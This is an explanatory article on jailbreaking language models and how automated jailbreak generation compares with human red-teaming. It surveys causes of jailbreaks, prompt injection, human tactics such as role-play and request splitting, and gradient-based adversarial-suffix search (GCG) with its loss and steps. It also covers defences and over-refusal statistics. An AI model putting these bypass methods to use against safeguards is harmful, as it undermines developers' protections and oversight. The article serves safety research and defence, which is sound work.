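# Automatic generation of jailbreak prompts, and how it compares with human red-teaming

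## What is a jailbreak, and what does a red-team test consist of?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media from its release in late 2022, most of them written by hand and improved by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have built many programs that generate them. Both people and programs now do red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, a program produces and improves the attacks. In *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for such programs, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues noted that companies still relied on manual red-teaming, which could not cover the range of situations a model might face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra listed new rounds of automated red-teaming among the checks on the release.

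### How refusal training works

A developer first trains a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including harmful requests. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, in the simplest form by training it further on harmful queries paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Other methods give the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and make the preferred one more probable, or reward the model for good answers that it generates. A model trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests is called an aligned model.

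Alignment greatly reduces harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful instructions, before and after alignment. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the aligned version to none. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

In the same experiments, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Aligned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers forced the base model to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no refusal training. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer to the aligned models, the chance that the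 models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50%. This suggests that much of the protection was in the first few words, and that an attacker who got past them met little further resistance.

Refusal training also causes over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to the training examples: the model learns to associate refusal with some of the innocent wording in harmful queries. The amount of over-refusal depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models in several ways and tested each on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and on 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. Training Gemma-2-9B on preferred and rejected answers cut the jailbreak success rate from 59.1% to 3.4%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from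 0.4% to 31.6%. Training it on written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful kept over-refusal at 0.8%, but 38.6% of the jailbreaks succeeded. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the model's refusal rate on harmless requests.

Developers have since moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward used to train GPT-5 that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours usefulness, so the model may answer part of a borderline question. A jailbreak of such a model may only draw out more detail than the developer wanted, which is harder to recognise than a refusal turned into compliance.

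### Why jailbreaks exist

A jailbreak, as *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out, releases something the model is able to produce but has learned to withhold. Older attacks on machine-learning classifiers instead cause mistakes, such as a wrong label on a picture. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak in terms of a request P that the model refuses. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the response to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) still uses essentially this definition, and states explicitly that an attack counts only if the model refuses the plain request.

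Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. A hypothetical model trained never to reveal how a detective novel ends can illustrate both.

They call one cause *competing objectives*. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a user asks for the murderer's name and adds that the answer must open with a delighted "yes". The added instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training to follow instructions makes it more likely to obey. Once it has written that opening, its original training makes it more likely to go on, because texts that begin with an eager yes seldom turn into refusals. This fits what Qi and colleagues later found about the first few tokens. Wei and colleagues tested the idea by varying the opening. An attack of this type worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, and on 6% when they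 replaced the enthusiastic opening with "Hello!".

The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its refusal training does. If someone asks the toy model for the murderer in Morse code, it may well understand the question because it has seen Morse on the web, but its refusal training was all in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues tested Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful requests in encoded form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the question. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack because it was more capable, not because its safety training was worse.

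Wei and colleagues tested models from 2023 and could not inspect how any of them were trained, so the two causes remain hypotheses with good indirect support. They are useful in practice because each suggests ways to invent attacks, and a single attack can combine them. The strongest combination in the study worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies attacks by who carries them out and whose restrictions they break. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the restrictions set by the model's creator. Most people use a model through a product whose developer adds further instructions, usually in a system prompt that comes before the conversation. In a *direct prompt injection*, the user gets around that developer's restrictions. The model may also read web pages,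 emails and files written by strangers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read.

For example, a bookshop might tell its chat assistant to talk only about books. If a customer gets it to write a sonnet about football, that is a direct injection, though a harmless one. If a publisher hides a line in a product review telling the assistant to recommend the publisher's own titles, that is an indirect injection, and the victim is the customer who asked for advice. Neither is a jailbreak, because the model's maker never trained it to refuse sonnets or recommendations.

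Injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey. Developers try to train models to make this distinction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), an OpenAI report on an automated attacker, describes an instruction hierarchy in which the model learns to put system and developer instructions above the user's, and all of them above text returned by a tool.

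Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap because, as *SoK* (2026) explains, people define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and a prompt injection by how it works. A customer who overrides the bookshop's instructions to get dangerous information has done both. But a jailbreak sent to a model with no system prompt is not a prompt injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. Definitions also vary between papers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that turn a system against its user, whereas Wallace and colleagues also include direct injections.

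The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because some of the strongest recent evidence on automated attacks is about injection. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and compared it with human red-teamers on indirect ones. Of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, ten were meant mainly to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, and their contest for human attackers covered only injection. We can't assume that these results apply to jailbreaks. A program can often check whether an injection succeeded, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email or deleted a file, but somebody has to decide whether the writing a jailbreak produces is harmful. Ranking instructions by their source, a defence against injection, also does nothing to stop a user who openly asks for something forbidden. OpenAI reports jailbreak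 and injection results separately for GPT-6 Astra, and claims an improvement over its predecessor on each.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights or gradients. The weights are the numbers set during training, and a gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can have it to a model whose weights are public. A black-box attack only sends inputs to the target and reads its outputs.

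Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, according to whether the attacker sees only the finished text or also the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. This matters because the probabilities can show small improvements that the text usually doesn't. Suppose a change of wording raises the chance of the toy model opening with "yes" from 0.1% to 2%. An attacker who sees the probabilities knows that the change helped, while one who reads only the text will almost certainly get another refusal and learn nothing. An attacker who lacks the necessary access to a closed model can also build the attack against an open model and then try it on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when this works.

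### One test from start to finish

A test starts from a behaviour that the model ought not to show. Mazeika and colleagues collected 510 of them for HarmBench, from cybercrime to copyright violation. The attack method turns the behaviour into one or more prompts. The target model responds to each; in HarmBench it writes up to 512 tokens and always picks the most probable next one, so that the same prompt gives the same response. Then a judge decides whether the response shows the behaviour. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model, and all of them make errors. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that the judge counts as successful:

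ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts, and f(xᵢ) is the target model's response to xᵢ. The judge, c, returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

In the detective novel example, suppose a tester picks ten novels and writes five prompts for each, which makes 50 responses. The judge finds the ending in ten of them: all five for one novel, three for another, and one each for two more. The same responses from the same model give a success rate of 20% (10 out of 50) if we count prompts, and 40% (4 out of 10) if we count novels and one success in five tries is enough.

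Both kinds of figure appear in the literature under the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally describes the share of *goals* the attacker reached, so its meaning depends on the number of tries allowed per goal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. The results of Wei and colleagues show the same effect. Their best single attack on Claude v1.3 worked on 84% of the 32 requests, but for every request, at least one of their 28 attacks worked. As a control, they also sent each request unaltered. Claude answered none of these and GPT-4 answered only 3%, so the remaining successes were due to the attacks.

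### The loop behind an attack

Most attackers, whether people or programs, try more than once. Nasr and colleagues describe the search for an attack as a loop of four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the most promising, and update the method that produces the next ones. They used this loop to organise attacks that broke most of the 12 defences, and it applies to both human and automated attacks.

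The study's human attackers were more than 500 contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes. Each contestant submitted a text, which the organisers' system inserted into material that an AI agent would read. The contestant could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and then learned whether the injection had worked. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants trimmed the texts that worked. One of the study's programs automated much the same process. A language model wrote new attacks based on earlier ones, a second model commented on the results and graded them, and a database kept the best for the next round. A model that writes attacks on a target model, as the first one did, is called an attacker model.

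| Step | Person | Gradient search | Search with an attacker model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes or edits a prompt | Uses gradients to pick replacement tokens | Attacker model rewrites earlier attempts | Attacker model writes new prompts |
| Score | Reads the response or an automatic verdict | Measures how probable the wanted output has become | Second model comments and gives a grade | Computes a reward from the target's behaviour |
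| Select | Keeps the most promising attempts | Keeps the best replacements | Keeps high scorers in a pool | Picks out attempts with high reward |
| Update | Changes approach | Edits the prompt and repeats | Gives attempts from the pool to the attacker model | Adjusts the attacker model's weights |

These methods differ mostly in how they score attempts and how they update. Gradient search needs white-box access and produces only the string it finds. Reinforcement learning can work without that access, and it produces a better attacker, much as practice improves a person. Scoring is easy to get wrong in all of them. Nasr and colleagues observe that if their search program received only a success-or-failure score, it would be guessing at random, because all failed attempts would look the same. They therefore gave it the target's responses and written comments on them. A human attacker gets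 similar feedback by reading the reply, and can tell a firm refusal from a hesitant one.

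## How do people find jailbreaks, and what does their work cost?

A human tester usually starts with a guess about why the model refuses, writes a prompt to get round that obstacle, and revises the guess after reading the reply. Suppose a company has trained a toy chatbot never to reveal the secret word "teapot". A tester asks for the word and the chatbot declines. She suspects that it reacts to the phrase "secret word", so she asks for a short scene in which a butler whispers the word to a guest. The chatbot writes the scene but leaves out what the butler whispers, which shows that it can detect the request without that phrase. But the scene places the butler next to a stove, so she guesses that the training covered the word but not facts about the object. She asks whether the object would fit in a shoebox, what people keep in it and whether it has a handle. The chatbot answers every question,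 and she works out the word from the answers.

A careful tester would then test which parts of the attack mattered. She might open a new conversation and ask only about the object, to see whether the butler scene helped. She might also try the questions on a chatbot with a different secret word. If they work there too, she has found a weakness in the training rather than a prompt that happened to work once.

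### The main tactics

Role-play, as in the butler scene, gives the model a character or story in which a refusal would seem out of place. Reframing keeps the request but changes its apparent purpose, for example by presenting it as a translation exercise or a history question. Splitting breaks a request into parts that each look harmless, like the questions about the teapot. In a multi-turn attack, which spans several messages in one conversation, the tester can also escalate. The tester starts with an innocent request and asks for slightly more each time, so that no single step looks large enough to refuse.

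In Wei and colleagues' terms, role-play relies mostly on competing objectives, while reframing and splitting rely mostly on mismatched generalisation. Image generators have similar gaps. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that DALL-E testers got past its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", which describe something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

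### Who does the testing

Many testers are ordinary users who share prompts online. Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and traced them to 131 communities. They found 28 accounts that kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for over 240 days. This work costs the developer nothing, but the developer can't choose what people test, and attackers can read the results too. Public claims can also be hard to settle. In June 2026, for example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of its newly released Claude Fable 5.

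Crowdworkers give a developer more control. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) paid 324 of them to converse with Anthropic's models, and released the resulting 38,961 attacks. After each message, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies. When the conversation ended, the worker rated how well the attack had worked. Not all of these attacks are jailbreaks in the strict sense, since some of the models had no safety training to bypass.

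Developers hire experts for subjects that need specialist knowledge. OpenAI has done this since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the choices involved. The company first decides which risks matter, then picks experts to match. For GPT-4 it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power, while for DALL-E 3 it focused more on misinformation and bias in pictures. It then chooses which version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. The released product has all its safeguards, but the public is already using it.

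Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving testers open-ended instructions for finding new risks, and set topics with an agreed way of reporting for more structured tests. Programmatic access lets testers send many prompts by script, while a chat window is closer to what users will see. Testers record the prompt, the response, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why, so that the company can turn useful findings into tests for later models.

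Prize contests open the work to almost anyone. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, launched a public platform called the Arena in September 2024, and its community grew to about 15,000 people. According to the company's chief executive, contestants in the first contest could jailbreak some open Chinese models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually jailbroken within about a day. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

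The Arena reopened in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes and tested indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Developers can reuse attacks from these contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 injection attacks selected from Arena contests in the first half of the year. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contestants wrote these attacks months before Astra came out, so the figures are a poor guide to how well attacks adapted to it would work.

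### What a jailbreak costs

The best figures on expert time come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had studied more than 30 leading models by late 2025. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model using a weakness that was already public, while breaking the later one took over 7 hours and required inventing a new attack.

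That is a 40-fold difference, but it is between two particular models on one of the best-defended topics. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and that basic attacks anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to human attackers in a prompt-injection contest. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into defences.

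Prices vary just as much. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Withstanding one test doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand others. Before GPT-5.6 was released, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. These times can't be compared with the 7 hours for biology to show a trend, because the topics and models differ.

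To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms more access than customers get and an interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and didn't make the model much worse at the task. The firms found none that met this standard. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how long a person working alone would need, because the firms used automated methods alongside human testers. In its own searches, OpenAI did find some new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit security flaws, and it then worked to block those jailbreaks.

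Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in new testers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. It also points out that a newly found jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks.

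The work can also be unpleasant, because somebody has to read what the model writes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a program wrote the attacks, but Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking their results.

### How instructions shape the findings

Feffer and colleagues wanted to know how much the results of red-teaming depend on the instructions. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises gave testers little instruction beyond making the AI behave badly, as Ganguli and colleagues had done, while others gave them lists of harms with a definition of each.

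They then ran an experiment with a language model in place of human testers. They took the instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises and had the model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail, from the broad category down to a specific example, which made 45 sets of instructions. The model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them by trial and error against five open target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

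On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only a broad harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category and 17.3% when they gave a specific example. These averages differ little, but the effect of detail depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, more detailed instructions led to fewer successes. Against GLM-5.2, the best-defended target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions described physical harm broadly, compared with about 5% when they were more precise. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm outright triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best, with 22.7% of attacks succeeding.

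Larger gaps appeared between instructions with and without worked examples of what to look for (21.7% against 14.4%). Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). But the researchers didn't vary the examples or definitions separately from the rest of the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts could be responsible for the gaps.

The result about the choice of harm is more solid, because the researchers controlled that choice. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the kind of harm testers were looking for nearly as much as the model they tested. The main patterns held when the researchers used a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker and again when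 they used it as the target. It is still unknown whether the patterns hold for human testers. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, whereas a person given a poor brief might ignore it and try something else.

### Why human attacks make a small training set

Developers would like to use successful attacks for adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them. For this they need many different attacks that work on the current model, and then new ones once training has changed it. People produce these slowly. Shen and colleagues found 1,405 prompts in the year of online activity they studied. At 7 hours each, a thousand new universal jailbreaks would take one expert about four years of full-time work. A developer could get more examples by combining each jailbreak with thousands of forbidden requests, but the examples from each jailbreak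 would all use the same trick, and the model might learn to recognise only that.

Large contests produce far more. In the 2025 contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded. But a contest takes months to organise, and because it rewards success, contestants have good reason to reuse attacks that already work. The attacks also target the models available at the time. OpenAI lists this as a general limit of red-teaming, since the findings describe a system at one moment and may not hold for the next version. As defences improve, developers need harder examples, but an hour of human work produces fewer successful attacks.

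Ahmad and colleagues describe one way around the shortage, a mixed method in which testers write a first set of prompts by hand and a program then generates many more from them.

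## How does gradient search find a jailbreak?

A program can also find jailbreaks without starting from human examples. The best-known method, a white-box attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the unchanged harmful request. The suffix begins as a row of exclamation marks, and the program replaces one token at a time, looking for replacements that make the target model more likely to comply.

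*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG when automatic searches had mostly failed against aligned models. An attacker can fool an image classifier by following the gradient and changing every pixel slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The number of possible suffixes is also enormous, since Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows around 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens.

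### The target and the loss

The search needs a score to compare suffixes. GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Earlier hand-written jailbreaks also tried to elicit this kind of opening, which exploits the weakness in the first few tokens that Qi and colleagues later measured.

Zou and colleagues used a target that begins with "Sure" and repeats the request. They considered "Sure" alone, but a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would produce that too. They also considered a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix built to produce one of them would be useless for other requests.

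If r is the request, s the suffix and t₁ … t_H the tokens of the target opening, the loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(s) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | r, s) = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | r, s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target, and it rises as the target becomes less likely. To compute the loss, the program feeds the model the request, suffix and target together and reads off the probability the model gave to each target token, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

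### One step of the search

Ideally, the program would try every possible replacement of a single token and keep the best. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, that would take about 640,000 evaluations per step, so GCG uses the gradient to decide which replacements are worth trying.

To get a gradient, the program represents each token as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Real text only ever produces ones and zeros, but the model's calculations would work with fractions too. The program can therefore ask how the loss would change if it turned one entry up slightly and another down. If g(i, v) is the gradient for token v at position i, the estimated effect of replacing the current token sᵢ with v is:

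ΔL ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, sᵢ)

One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for every token at every position.

For the toy model that refuses to reveal how a detective novel ends, suppose the suffix has two tokens and the vocabulary consists of "!", "tea", "please", "blue" and "seven". The suffix starts as "! !" and the target opening is "Sure thing". The model gives "Sure" a probability of 1%, and "thing" 50% once it has written "Sure". The target therefore has a probability of 0.5%, and the loss is −ln 0.005 = 5.30.

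There are eight possible replacements. The program keeps the two most promising tokens for each position, which gives a shortlist of four, and picks three of the four at random to try out:

| New suffix | Estimated change in loss | Actual probability of target | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ! please | −1.6 | 1.0% | 4.61 |
| seven ! | −1.1 | 0.4% | 5.52 |
| tea ! | −0.9 | (not picked) | (not picked) |
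| ! blue | −0.7 | 2.0% | 3.91 |

The program keeps "! blue", which has the lowest actual loss, and starts the next step from there. The gradient had ranked "please" first, and its prediction for "seven" was wrong. Such errors are common because the gradient estimates the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses the gradient only for the shortlist and runs the model to make the final choice.

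In the standard settings, the suffix has 20 tokens and the shortlist has 256 replacements for each position, or 5,120 in all. The program tries 512 of them at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at 513,000 for a suffix built against two models. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a run took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors, far too long to repeat for every example in adversarial training.

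Small details of the search greatly affect its success rate. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical to GCG, but it picks one position at random before each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make a model output an exact harmful sentence, using the same number of evaluations for both. GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, and 57% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

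The search works with tokens, but the attacker has to send text. The target system may split that text into different tokens, which can ruin the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG to prompt injection and deals with this problem by rejecting any replacement that doesn't survive conversion to text and back to tokens.

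### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works for only one request is of limited use, so Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, which work for many requests. The program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for replacements that reduce the total. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far, which gave better results than starting with all of them. To find a suffix that works on several models, the program also adds their losses together, which is straightforward if the models share a vocabulary.

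Zou and colleagues built one suffix for each model using 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B. Suffixes built for a single request worked only 56% of the time on Llama-2, so building for many requests seems to have helped the search succeed, as well as making the suffix more widely usable.

Even a suffix built for one request often works on a few others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 such suffixes, built against a small Gemma 2 model, on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on at least 2% of the instructions, which is a low threshold, and the suffixes varied widely in strength.

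### Do suffixes transfer to other models?

What drew most attention in 2023 was that suffixes built on small open models worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues built theirs on Vicuna and a second open model, Guanaco, and tested them on 388 new requests. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
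| One suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the bottom row, the attacker gets up to four tries per request, and for PaLM 2 the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt. People have often quoted these higher figures as if they described a single suffix. Human help raised the rate further on GPT-3.5, where one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed and got nearly all of them to work.

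Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it. They also found that success on other models rose for roughly the first half of the 500-step search and then began to fall, as the suffix became too specific to the models it was built on.

Later tests found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. On average, the suffixes had no effect on three of the open models trained on human or AI preferences. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 didn't work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa. Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, but they don't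 claim that such suffixes are impossible.

The choice of target model explains much of the disagreement. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) built attacks on each of five older open models and tested them on the other four. Attacks built on the other models worked on Vicuna for 52% to 73% of requests, but on Llama-2 for at most 1%. These figures count an attack as successful if the string worked either before or after the request. Strings built as suffixes on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time when placed after the request, and 73% of the time when the attacker could also put them before it. Testing strings only in their original position can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

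Whether a suffix works also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses 10,000 suffixes per model and relates their success to the model's "refusal direction", a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies refusal. Requests that produced this pattern more weakly were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes transferred to them more often.

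Suffixes have mostly transferred poorly to newer commercial models. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) have since extended their paper *Faster-GCG* to newer models, using their improved version of GCG to build suffixes on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model released in February 2026. These suffixes had a success rate of 21.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6% on GPT-5-mini. For prompt injection, Hofer and colleagues found that strings built on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. An attacker who can only copy suffixes from small models now has a poor chance against most of these systems, though the success rate on Sonnet 4 is still high enough to matter.

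### Why the suffixes look like gibberish

GCG suffixes are typically a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation. The loss depends only on the probability of the target opening, so readable text gets no advantage, and unreadable strings far outnumber readable ones. Some suffixes do contain hints of meaning. Zou and colleagues found one with a legible instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure", which is close to the search's objective.

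Human testers would be unlikely to think of such strings, but a program can easily spot them. Jain and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, its logarithm is the average negative log-probability of each token given those before it:

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

An ordinary sentence scores low and a random jumble scores high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request that had no suffix, so that the filter would respond to the suffix and not the topic. One version of the filter scored the whole prompt, and another scored it in windows of 10 tokens so that a long normal passage couldn't hide a short strange one. The windowed version caught every GCG attack on all five models they tested. The whole-prompt version let through 1% of attacks on one model and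 none on the others.

The windowed filter also wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 15% when Vicuna computed the scores. Jain and colleagues thought refusing one harmless request in ten would be unacceptable, so they suggested using the filter to select prompts for a second check instead.

One such check is to have another model paraphrase the prompt before the target sees it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request but usually drops a meaningless suffix. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. On Alpaca, another open model, the rate fell from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% to 15% worse on the researchers' quality test.

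Jain and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. They added perplexity to GCG's loss to search for suffixes that were both effective and fluent, but these were hard to find. When they weighted fluency as heavily as they could without breaking the attack, nearly all the suffixes passed the simple filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Paraphrasing was easier to beat. With white-box access to the paraphrasing model, GCG found an input that made it copy out a 10-token adversarial string exactly. The attack would be harder without that access.

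Perplexity filters succeeded partly because of the search methods used in 2023, and newer methods evade them better. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack that takes its candidates from a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining a whole passage rather than writing from left to right. Its suggestions are more fluent because the model has learned what normal text looks like. The attack needs no gradients from the target, and both perplexity filters and models that screen prompts caught it less often than rival attacks. Even ordinary GCG suffixes can get past some filters. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate from 58.2% to 22.8%, whereas Jain and colleagues had reported complete protection.

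### Search without gradients

An attacker can also search without the gradient. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search, which needs only the probabilities of the target's output tokens. The search starts with a 25-token suffix and changes a few neighbouring tokens at random. It keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more probable as the first word of the answer, and otherwise discards it. It repeats this step up to 10,000 times and can restart up to ten times.

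Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the search with two other techniques. They put the request inside a template they wrote by hand and sometimes adapted to the model. They also started the search on harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easy one, a technique they call self-transfer. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked, the template with random search worked on 50%, and all three together worked on 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template alone worked on 28% and all three together on 96%.

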